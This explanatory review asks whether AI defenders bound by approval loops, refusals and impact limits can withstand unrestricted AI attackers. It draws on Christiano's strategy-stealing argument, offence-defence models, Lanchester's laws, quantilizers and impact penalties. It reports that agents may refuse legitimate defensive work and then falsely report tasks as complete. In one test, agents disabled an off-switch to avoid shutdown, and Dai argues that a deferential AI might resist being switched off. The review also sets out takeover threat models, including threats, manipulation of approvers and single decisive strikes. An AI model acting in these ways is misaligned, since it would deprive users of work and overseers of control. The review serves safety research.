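# Whether safety-restricted AI can defend against unrestricted AI

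## What it means for a restricted AI to defend

Companies and governments use AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with software tools, to protect computer networks. Many of these agents work under safety limits. An agent that finds an intruder on a company's server may need a human analyst's approval before it disconnects the machine, while the AI agent that broke in can act without approval. Whether a restricted system can protect people against an unrestricted one matters in network security, weapons design, and planning for advanced AI that escapes human control.

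A restricted defender is an AI that people use for protection and that must follow safety limits set by others. An unrestricted attacker is an AI without such limits, or a group of people using one. The AI may lack limits because its makers left them out, someone stole the model or removed its safeguards, or its developers lost control of it.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 82 security systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by how much each does without human approval. Of the 47 offensive systems, 39 (83%) plan and carry out a whole attack with little or no human involvement. Only 5 of the 35 defensive systems (14.3%) need as little human involvement. These are mostly research systems, and the offensive ones often run in sealed test environments where a mistake harms nobody, so the figures are a poor guide to what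 criminals and security teams use. But defensive systems have less freedom because quarantining a machine or cutting a network connection can seriously damage the organisation they protect, and that is also true outside the laboratory.

### Four kinds of restriction

Approval is the most familiar restriction. A deferential AI, which some researchers call corrigible, accepts human direction, correction and shutdown. An approval loop makes it wait for a human to authorise an action before taking it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a looser version called an "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides in advance which actions the machine may take at full speed. For example, the machine could be allowed to slow down a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords, because the organisation can undo this. Actions outside the envelope require approval, and the machine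 is not given the ability to take any that cannot wait for it.

A second restriction is the bounded goal, a task with a definite end and a limited set of means. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of defensive agents, each agent investigates and writes a structured report, and a written manifest limits what the agent may request in that report. An agent might conclude that breaking into the intruder's machines is the surest protection, but it cannot request that step unless the manifest lists it.

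A third restriction is caution, which designers can build in as an impact limit or as risk aversion. An impact limit is a rule or penalty that keeps an agent from changing its surroundings more than a set amount, such as a ban on taking more than two servers offline at once. Risk aversion changes which gambles the agent prefers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) gives the example of a choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The flip pays $50 on average, so an agent indifferent to risk takes it. The paper's target agent values an amount of money x at u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), a curve that flattens as x grows. To that agent the flip is worth about $38, so it takes the $40, though it would still choose the flip over a sure $5.

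The safety argument is that an AI with these preferences would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on a rebellion, even if its goals had gone wrong. The preferences concern the agent's own resources, and it is an open question whether they would also make the agent timid when defending. But training can overshoot. One of the four models that Dhoot and colleagues trained was too cautious on every test item that offered a gamble close to the point of indifference.

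The remaining restriction is refusal, when a model or its provider declines a request it judges unsafe. A security analyst may paste in malicious software, ask how it works, and get no answer because the question looks like an attacker's. The analyst can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) warns that an autonomous agent may fail silently and report the task as complete. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, put a layer of fixed rules underneath the language model in their defensive system, partly so that the rules keep responding if the model's provider refuses to process material from the incident.

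### "Cannot" and "may not"

A defender that lacks an ability differs from one that has the ability but isn't allowed to use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models gives an example of the second case. Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is reserved for vetted users, have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model can do). Additional safeguards stop Fable from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity that it is able to do. Its predecessor, Fable 5, combined both limits. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, reported that Fable 5 handed risky requests to an older model that lacked the reasoning ability to complete them.

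A defender that has the ability to do a task but lacks permission can gain its full strength as soon as the right person agrees, but permission doesn't help if the ability is missing. Attackers can also escape limits on permission by choosing models without refusals or training the refusals away.

Some restrictions weaken a defender less than they seem to, because the forbidden action would be a bad one anyway. Boboila and colleagues give the example of an intruder who has stolen the password to the main administrator account on a company network. They conclude that no autonomous system can safely reset the password, even though a reset is the obvious remedy. Copies of the password sit in service settings, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network, and nobody has a reliable way to list them all first. Staff would also need the same account to recover the network.

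### The stages of defence, and what counts as success

Defence has four parts. Preventing means finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Detecting means noticing an attack under way, repelling means stopping it or limiting its spread, and recovering means restoring what the attacker damaged and working out what happened.

The restrictions hinder some stages of defense more than others. Reading logs changes nothing on the network, so approval rules and impact limits hardly slow detection. Prevention can often wait a day for approval, but refusals hinder it because a search for weaknesses looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker runs it. Recovery also leaves time for people to take part. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that after autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, AI-assisted analysis cut the time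 needed to reconstruct events from days to hours. Repelling an attack is the hardest stage for a restricted AI because it requires disruptive action on working systems while the attacker is still moving. Shahriar and colleagues, who divide the stages more finely by adapting US government guidance on security incidents, found 27 papers on detection and only 6 on live response.

A defence succeeds if it keeps losses tolerable, even if it does not destroy the opponent. Boboila and colleagues score their system throughout the attack, not only at the end, on how far the attacker gets, how badly the organisation's most important systems are harmed, and how much disruption the defender itself causes. A defender that blocks a stolen administrator account and calls a human may have done well even though the intruder is still at large.

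This standard depends on losses staying limited. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) consider attempts by an AI to take over from humans. They favour a defence in many imperfect layers, where one layer catches what another misses. They also raise an objection to it, the "single domain theorem", which says that if the attacker can win in one area, and winning there is enough for takeover, the defender's strength everywhere else is useless. Engineered pathogens might be such an area, if one could be made deadly enough. As stated, the theorem is nearly true by definition, so it matters only if such an area exists. They leave open how strong an attacker would have to be in it.

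### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can change merely because both sides spend more, although people often talk as if it were a fixed property of a technology.

Their example from computer security concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random until none are left. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

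min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker's average number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 at an effort of 2 each to 2.5 at 5, then falls to 1.6 at 8 and zero at 10. When effort is low, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. As effort grows, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few that only the attacker finds.

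Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground war. The Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian frontier, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan took advantage of that gap. Cost seems to have been one reason for it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have fared notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

The later shift toward defence requires that the defender can eventually cover every route of attack. Missile defence probably fails this condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in one another's way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model of missile defence, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected hits. It is also uncertain whether software meets the condition. The zero-day model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws, but programmers do so constantly. On the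 other hand, if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender gains. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the attacker directs its AI against whatever the defender has deployed, so each further unit of defensive spending achieves less.

### The handicap

The handicap is what a restriction costs the defender. It has three components: delay, lower performance on a task, and strategies ruled out.

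Delay matters most when the attacker is fast. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst who needs ten minutes to approve a disconnection uses a third of the average time and is far too late in the fastest case. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, so its figures deserve some caution.

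Lower performance means that the defender still does a task but does it worse. Anthropic expects the filters on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless requests. Narrow rules have a similar effect. Boboila and colleagues ran an attack whose traces were too faint for any fixed threshold to detect, and the rule-based layer alone lost all five targets. With the language model added, the system protected all five. The simulated attacker tried other routes when one failed, but it did not study the defender and adapt, so the result may overstate how well the combined system defends.

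The clearest limits on a defensive AI's strategies come from the law. An attacking AI can spread to any server it breaks into and use stolen money to hire people, as otto.barten and Martin point out, while a defensive AI has to act within the law because its owners are liable for what it does.

More spending does not offset all of these limits equally, as the zero-day formula helps to show. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not apply the formula to safety limits, but the extension is simple. Suppose one restriction makes the defender half as effective at finding flaws, and another puts two of the ten flaws off limits, perhaps because they are in a supplier's software that the defender has no right to probe. The table gives the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows.

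| Effort on each side | No handicap | Defender half as effective | Two flaws off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The half-effective defender does very badly in the middle of the range, but it can overcome this by spending enough. The defender that is barred from looking at the last two openings cannot close them however much it spends, although at low effort the ban makes no difference. The table omits delay because the model has both sides make their whole investment at once.

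### Two opposed claims

Some researchers hold that defence needs autonomy comparable to the attacker's. Boboila and colleagues note that security teams have long used automation to detect suspicious events and run scripted responses, while human analysts decide which alerts are real and what to do about them. They argue that this arrangement was sound when attacks moved at human speed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a critique of European rules on product security, also concludes that defenders must operate at the attacker's speed. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further, arguing that only agents able to attack can match the scale of AI attackers.

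The opposing claim is that resources, position and numbers can make up for missing autonomy. Its general form is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that a similarly sized group of humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI can use to gain influence. In computer security the argument is often about position. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that a complete attack commonly takes several actions, each of which is a chance to detect it. Defenders may also have money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, as otto.barten and Martin acknowledge. Not all do, however, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes under-resourced organisations with old computer systems that face better-equipped attackers and lack the capacity to adopt AI defences.

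Nobody has settled the matter by measurement. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* finds no common measure of offensive and defensive speed, so neither side has an established advantage. The two camps are also closer in practice than their claims suggest. BlueSTAR acts without asking for approval, but it chooses from a fixed list of actions and leaves the administrator's password to a human. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires human authority but allows the AI to take any action at full speed if the organisation can reverse it. The harder disagreement is over actions that cannot wait for a human and cannot be undone.

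## Majority resources against an unaligned minority

A restricted defender may not need as much freedom as an attacker if the people behind it have far more resources. The best-known argument of this kind is in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people do not share, controls 1%. Resources can be money, computing power, land or anything else that gives its owner influence. The hope is that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving purposes humans like.

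### From a symmetric game to flexible influence

The mathematical part of the argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game the players' shares always add up to one, so nobody can enlarge or destroy the prize. Taylor's games are also symmetric, so if two players trade places, they trade payoffs and nothing else changes. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's side, with every group choosing its moves by the same method as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 sides can then expect 1% of the prize, so the humans together can expect 99%.

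Taylor proves a general version. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the shares on average. The coalition splits into k − 1 groups of the minority's size, and each group copies the minority's method. Each group then gets as many shares on average as the minority, so the minority averages at most 1/k of the total. Christiano's case is k = 100.

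A majority that falls between two of these fractions can get less than its size would suggest. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize. Two allies pick different colours. The other three do best to divide two and one, which puts one of them in the smaller group with one ally. Three-fifths of the players then get only half the prize.

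Real contests also differ from the game in what the players want. An AI that wants paperclips can plan for them from the start, but humans do not yet know what they want from the distant future. They therefore need what Christiano calls flexible influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide. The strategy-stealing assumption, which connects this idea to Taylor's result, is that a human group can win about as much flexible influence as an unaligned AI of similar size, whatever strategy the AI uses.

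"Stealing" is a term from game theory. In the discussion under the post, Christiano explains that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy. This differs from watching the opponent and copying its moves, which would leave the humans one move behind.

The assumption is plausible because many ways of gaining influence do not depend on what the influence is for. For example, an aligned AI can earn money in the same way as an unaligned one. Strategies that depend on working with people who share one's values favour the majority, because a minority cannot find as many allies. Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption and that it "isn't really true", but he considers it close enough to the truth to plan with, provided that people look for the ways it can fail.

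Taylor's proof assumes that every player has the same moves, and safety limits conflict with that assumption. Approval loops delay some moves and refusals rule out others, so the 99 groups can no longer play as the AI does. The proof also requires the majority to know the minority's method. Taylor adds that in reality the best way to gain resources depends on a player's location and circumstances, and it is not obvious how to copy a method suited to another player's situation.

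### Advantages the majority cannot copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Five apply whether or not the defender is restricted: people may fail to align AI at all, which he considers the most important danger; values may drift between generations; institutions may pursue agendas of their own; agents with simple goals may cooperate more easily than humans do; and civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, with consequences that are hard to predict. The other six are a bigger problem for a defender that has people to protect and rules to follow.

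Humans are fragile, so an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on, and the defender has no equivalent threat. The AI may be more vulnerable in other ways, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. As an extreme remedy, Christiano mentions putting some humans into cold storage and reviving them later, though he doubts that this will ever be necessary. A defender under an approval loop could not store everyone, because people in storage cannot approve its actions.

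An attacker can also try to change what people want. If a defender's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, an attacker who can manipulate Paul does not need to kill him. The defender could keep Paul away from other people except under controlled conditions, but Christiano expects people to find that a much greater burden than physical isolation from danger. A simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, may also be easier to spread than a subtle one, and people with subtle values cannot copy the campaign used to spread it. Persuasion is of more immediate use against an AI that waits for approval, because the attacker needs to convince only the person who approves.

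Threats are another strategy that a majority may be unable to copy. A 1% minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the majority cannot credibly make the same threat because it wants the world to survive. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden notes that Taylor's argument does not cover such cases because it applies only when the prize has a fixed size.

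The threat's effectiveness depends on how likely the majority thinks the minority is to carry it out. To illustrate, if that probability is p, refusing leaves the majority with 99(1 − p)% of the resources on average. Conceding leaves it with 50%, so conceding is better only if p is above about 49%. A smaller demand is harder to refuse. If the minority asks for 10%, conceding is better once p exceeds about 9%. This calculation covers a single threat, and a majority that concedes once may invite others.

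A reckless agent can use productive strategies that a cautious one avoids. An agent that repeatedly risks everything will usually ruin itself, but a lucky one can pull ahead. Christiano doubts that recklessness matters much, because causing extinction on purpose is far easier than causing it by accident, though he adds that this is a fact about technology and could change. His argument also offers little reassurance to a defender, which has to stop deliberate attackers too.

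People also care about things other than winning. If humans put only a tenth of their 99% of resources into influencing the future while the AI puts in all of its 1%, the AI supplies about 9% of the total and can expect about that share of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, and the majority might recover it by taxing savers.

Scruples about how to acquire resources are harder to deal with. An agent without them could keep increasing its share, and Christiano thinks strong scruples probably make the assumption fail unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects human preferences to be mostly compatible with defence but is not confident. A defensive AI has less choice than a person about its scruples, since the law imposes some of them.

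### An AI that inherits its user's mistakes

The argument holds only if an aligned AI can accept human direction and also plan as well as its unaligned rival. Wei Dai, who debated the post with Christiano in the comments, doubts that one system can do both. A deferential AI respects what its user wants in the short term, but the user may not see the value of a strategic location or of a technology that takes years to develop. An AI that respects such mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's goals and pursues them directly, and an unaligned AI can exploit the difference.

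Dai compares the user's situation to playing chess against a superhuman machine. The human player can see that the machine is gaining better positions, but knowing this doesn't help them choose a move. The only remedy is to hand every decision to another machine that plays to win, in which case the human no longer directs the play.

Christiano replies that he has broader preferences in mind, closer to an order to make money and keep the user in control of it. Such an order leaves the AI free to choose how, whereas an order to start a car company would make the AI depend on its user's business sense. He also means preferences on reflection, roughly what the user would want after thinking the matter through. A user who understood the situation would want the AI to gather whatever resources turn out to be useful, so it can gather them even if the user has not thought of them.

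This partly answers the complaint about competitiveness, but it makes the AI less deferential in the ordinary sense. Dai points out that the AI might resist being switched off by its actual user if it concludes that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that people may want to enforce deference as protection against error, even when they would not prefer it on reflection. But enforced deference depends on what a real person decides at the time, so that person's mistakes and slowness again make the AI less competitive.

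A restricted defender must choose between acting at full speed on an unchecked prediction of what people would approve and waiting for their actual approval. Waiting causes delay and loses good plans that the checker rejects. Dai and Christiano both discuss using other AI systems to help a person judge a plan they don't fully understand. That could save some of the good plans, but the attacker would still have time to act during the check.

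### Growth at unequal speeds

A large majority can absorb the loss from a one-time delay, but a restriction that slows growth shrinks that majority every month. The model below illustrates this with assumed numbers and leaves out fighting, trade and theft.

The defender starts with 99 units of some resource, such as computing power, and the attacker starts with 1. The attacker doubles its holdings every 4 months. The defender doubles every 5, as if each four-month round of expansion needed another month of human review. If the initial lead is L to 1 and the doubling times are a months for the attacker and d months for the defender, the two sides are equal after

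t = log₂(L) × a × d / (d − a)

months. For a lead of 99 the logarithm is about 6.63, so parity comes after about 133 months, or eleven years. If the review takes as long as the work, so that the defender doubles every 8 months, parity comes after about 53 months. The table adds other starting leads and a defender that doubles every 4.5 months.

| Starting lead | Months to parity, defender doubling every 4.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
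|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 114 | 63 | 25 |
| 99 to 1 | 239 | 133 | 53 |
| 999 to 1 | 359 | 199 | 80 |

The defender's growth rate matters more here than the size of its initial lead. Starting with 999 units instead of 99 increases the time until parity by only 50%, while cutting the defender's doubling time from 8 months to 5 makes it 2.5 times as long. Spending on faster review may therefore improve safety more than spending the same amount on additional hardware.

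The longer times in the table are not realistic. In the 133-month case, the attacker would have to multiply its resources almost ten-billion-fold to match the defender's, and chips, electricity or land would run short well before that. A shortage probably favours the defender, which already owns most of the resources. But once no unclaimed resources are left, the attacker can grow only by taking what others have.

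### Numbers against quality

Military theorists have two simple models of a fight between a large force and a better one, both of which F. W. Lanchester proposed in 1916. Let B be the number of defenders and R the number of attackers, and let b and r be the fighting value of a single unit on each side. Under Lanchester's square law every unit can fire at any enemy, so each side's losses depend on how many opponents are shooting:

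dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the fight. The sides are evenly matched when bB² = rR², so a 10 to 1 advantage in numbers offsets a 100-fold advantage in the quality of each unit.

Lanchester meant the linear law for hand-to-hand combat, in which a soldier can engage only one opponent at a time. Each side's losses are then proportional to B × R, and bB − rR stays constant. Under this law, the same 10 to 1 advantage in numbers offsets only a 10-fold advantage in quality.

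The choice of law can change which side wins. Suppose 1,000 defensive agents meet 100 attacking agents, each 50 times as effective as a defender. The defenders win with about 707 left under the square law, but under the linear law the attackers destroy all the defenders and have 80 left.

Which law fits better depends partly on whether the larger side can combine its forces. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes two extremes in fights between animal groups. In one, the battle is a series of duels, and surplus members of the larger group wait until an opponent becomes available. In the other, several members of the larger group attack an isolated opponent together, and numbers can have a disproportionate effect. Restrictions on where an AI may act make a defence more like a series of duels. If each company's agents may work only on that company's network, a thousand companies cannot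 combine their agents against an intruder who attacks them one after another.

Neither law fits the historical record well. In *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Rubio-Campillo (2016) tested them on more than a thousand land battles between 1620 and 1905, divided into four periods. Rubio-Campillo ran a million simulations of each model for each period, using the real army sizes and randomly varying the soldiers' relative quality. None of the 500 runs that came closest to the recorded casualties used the linear or the square law. In the best model for every period, each side's losses depended on its own size, and both armies fought less effectively as they tired. A larger army does not inflict heavier losses in that model, so a defender should not count on the hundredfold offset.

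In the same data, numbers mattered somewhat more in later wars. Rubio-Campillo estimated that the average gap in fighting quality fell from 2.4 to 1 in the seventeenth century to 1.6 to 1 after 1861, and suggests that size mattered more as training and tactics became standard. Numbers might likewise matter more between AI systems of similar ability. But a hundredfold gap in quality is far larger than those averages, and agents that can copy themselves or change tactics in seconds may not wear each other down as armies do. Even for human armies, *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* treats the square-law equations as relevant to static trench warfare and recommends simulating individual units where movement, decisions and psychology matter.

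### When one strike is enough

Both models assume a prolonged contest. The growth model compares the two sides' total resources and leaves out anything the attacker could do before parity. In Lanchester's laws, losses build up gradually, so the survivors can keep fighting. Neither model applies if a single strike kills or disables the defenders at the outset. The outcome then depends on whether the attacker has the resources for that strike, however much the defender owns.

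The growth model illustrates the difference. The attacker again starts with 1 unit of resources and doubles them every 4 months, and a decisive strike, perhaps with an engineered plague, requires 10 units. The attacker reaches that amount after about 13 months. At that point, a defender that doubles every 5 months still has 62 times the attacker's resources, and one that doubles every 8 months has 31 times as much.

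The defender's lead in resources helps only if the defender has already used some of it to make the strike require more resources, detect preparations for it or keep people alive afterwards. Copying the attacker's strategy doesn't help, because retaliation doesn't bring back the dead. Faster growth alone doesn't help either, because the date of the strike depends only on the attacker.

### Stopping the minority instead

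Christiano partly answers these difficulties at the end of the post, where he says that a majority can stop a minority from carrying out its strategy instead of having to copy it. In a comment summarising the post, Rohin Shah gives the example of humans coordinating to shut down unaligned AI systems.

Taylor's theorem shows how large a majority's advantage can be. In one game, every player picks a number from 1 to k, and the players who match the majority's choice split the prize. A majority coalition picks a number at random and tells all its members. Each outsider has a 1 in k chance of guessing it, so with 100 numbers the outsiders can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they make up nearly half of the players. But the majority has to keep the number secret, and Taylor thinks a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The proportional guarantee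 that Christiano uses does not need such a secret.

Stopping a minority also requires the majority to find it in time and agree on what to do. By the growth model's rough estimate, the majority might have 53 months if the attacker needs parity and the defender's resources double every 8 months, but only 13 if a strike requires ten times the attacker's initial resources. An approval loop that delays an ordinary shutdown by a day would make little difference over either period, but that delay would be too long for a defence that begins only when the strike does.

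Shah is less sure how the world would reach the situation Christiano starts from. He agrees that people will probably keep their share of resources if they have solved alignment, hold 99% of the resources and do not fight among themselves. He worries more that developers will fail to align AI and deploy it anyway, in which case he expects unaligned systems to get most of the resources.

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) doubts that good values would compete successfully even if people had solved alignment. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so they would benefit from an agreement they could both trust. He distinguishes this from competing with an agent that likes the race itself, where no such agreement is available.

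His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for another purpose, even making paperclips, could not copy this strategy without destroying what they wanted to use.

Carlsmith also gives examples that more closely resemble a restricted defender's limits. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail humans to protect, and may stop to consider whether a strategy causes suffering while a less reflective rival goes ahead. He argues that human labour will eventually be wildly uncompetitive with machine labour, but that human values could still compete if AIs did the work on people's behalf. Requiring human approval puts human labour back into the defence, often when speed matters most.

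The share of the future that locust-like agents could take depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and estimates that leaving such agents alone would reduce the future's value by about 20% on average. Carlsmith says he is not an expert in the physics, but he is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare.

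Carlsmith himself concludes that the best futures would need substantial limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. Christiano proposes the same remedy, which Carlsmith finds frightening but possibly necessary. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and control over everyone else, and he warns that the result could be totalitarian rule or an end to growth and discovery.

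## Cautious agents against an unconstrained optimiser

Christiano's argument assumes that defenders can use the attacker's strategy or something equally good, but a cautious agent deliberately gives up some strategies. Two designs for such agents, the quantilizer and attainable utility preservation, are defined precisely enough to work out what each would do under attack. Both are meant to prevent accidental damage by an AI, and neither models an opponent.

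### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor, whose coalition theorem Christiano used, proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, so it can cause harm that the score leaves out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and accidentally causes a crash.

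A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a competent person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the person might take.

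Discarding the lower-ranked actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. This gives a limit on harm. For any kind of harm that is never negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

The limit covers even harms the designers did not foresee. Suppose a network defender uses q = 0.01 and its trusted distribution comes from human analysts, whose responses cause $1,000 of unforeseen damage on average. The quantilizer's responses then cause at most $100,000 of such damage on average. If the analysts wreck the network once in ten million decisions, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000.

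Suppose that only one plan can stop an attack, and the analysts would choose it one time in a million. Even if the agent correctly ranks this plan first, the plan makes up only one ten-thousandth of the top 1%, so the agent picks it one time in 10,000. An unconstrained optimiser that ranked the plans equally well would pick it every time. The table shows what happens if the designers lower q.

| q | Chance of picking the one-in-a-million plan | Limit on expected harm, compared with the analysts |
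|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times |
| 0.000002 | 1 in 2 | 500,000 times |
| 0.000001 | Certain | 1,000,000 times |

To make the agent a hundred times as likely to find the plan, the designers must accept a limit on harm that is a hundred times as high. The actual harm may be far below this worst-case limit, but designers use a quantilizer because they can't tell in advance which high-scoring plans are harmful.

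The design does much better against an attack that many ordinary responses would stop. If 1% of the analysts' responses work and the agent ranks them correctly, it always picks one that works. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes a similar point about tasks with many winning policies, and estimates, without testing it, that a quantilizer might give up only about 20% of its observed reward.

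An attacker can influence how common the winning responses are, and it will prefer attacks the defenders haven't prepared for. Defenders can reduce this advantage by rehearsing, but only against attacks that someone has imagined. If training raises the frequency of the right response from one in a million to one in a hundred, the same quantilizer picks it every time.

Defence also takes more than one decision, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that stopping an intruder takes three moves, each of which the analysts would make one time in a hundred. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 to each move separately makes all three, but the limit on harm from the whole sequence rises to 100 × 100 × 100, or a million times. If it applies q = 0.01 to complete three-move plans, the limit stays at 100, but the winning plan is again one in a million. Choosing each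 move separately is safe if the harms add up, but an opponent can look for moves that are harmless individually and disastrous together.

The limit also helps little when ordinary actions are dangerous. In an emergency, an experienced analyst's typical response might take a hospital's computers offline, and a limit of a hundred times that harm is very loose.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simple games where the agent's score differed from the true aim. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned, so an ordinary optimiser leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers came closer to the true aim than the optimisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers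 were somewhat worse in the other two games. None of the games had an opponent that could exploit the agent's caution.

Carey also shows that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on what the score doesn't measure. A quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the unmeasured harm could be unlimited but the unmeasured benefit is limited. If the reverse is true, either imitation or full optimisation does better. A defender that will otherwise lose everything may be close to this second case, because a mistake can't leave it much worse off than the attack will. The mistake could still harm people outside the contest.

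*when to use quantilization* adds that a quantilizer suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough, but that "the jury is still out" on whether any such task would decide a contest between AIs.

### Penalising an agent for its impact

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is a form of impact limit. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it for agents whose designers may have specified the wrong goal. The agent has a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

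Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty measures the change the agent causes relative to what it could achieve after doing nothing.

The reasoning is that actions with large side effects tend to affect many goals at once. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many unrelated goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers intended. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that preserving the ability to pursue as few as five random goals was enough to prevent side effects.

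The inaction baseline compares what the agent does with doing nothing. The original version compares the world with one in which the agent has never acted. AUP uses a stepwise version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

Inaction can be dangerous, although much work on cautious decisions treats it as safe. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), for instance, describes avoiding all action as the extreme that ensures safety but has no practical use. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the counterexample of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. A defender under attack has the same problem, and the attacker can choose when to attack.

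Suppose an intruder is about to lock the defender out of a network. If the defender stops the intruder, its auxiliary values add up to 10. If it does nothing, they add up to 2. Stopping the intruder therefore has an impact of 8, or 4 after dividing by the scale of 2. With λ = 0.67, the default in the tests by Turner and colleagues, the defender loses about 2.7 points for acting. If the reward for stopping the intruder is 1, the defender scores higher by doing nothing.

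A smaller attack gives the opposite result. If doing nothing would leave the values at 8, the impact is 2, the scaled penalty is about 0.17, and the agent acts. Assuming that one action stops the attack and affects all the auxiliary goals in the same direction, an agent with these settings stops attacks that would reduce its attainable value by less than about 60% and permits worse ones.

Part of the problem is that the penalty is divided by a scale that shrinks as the attack becomes more damaging. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to use the penalty for some mild action as the scale. This scale doesn't shrink with the damage, but the penalty for a rescue still grows with the amount rescued.

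### Repairs to the baseline

AUP penalises both increases and decreases in what the agent can achieve. Penalising only decreases would let the defender stop a takeover without a penalty, but it can also lead the agent to resist shutdown. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent was about to be shut down and could reach its goal only by disabling the off-switch. Agents with a decrease-only penalty disabled it, because staying on did not reduce any auxiliary value. Agents with the full penalty accepted shutdown. The formula has no term for who is shutting the agent down, so the full penalty makes the agent accept shutdown by an intruder as well as by its owner.

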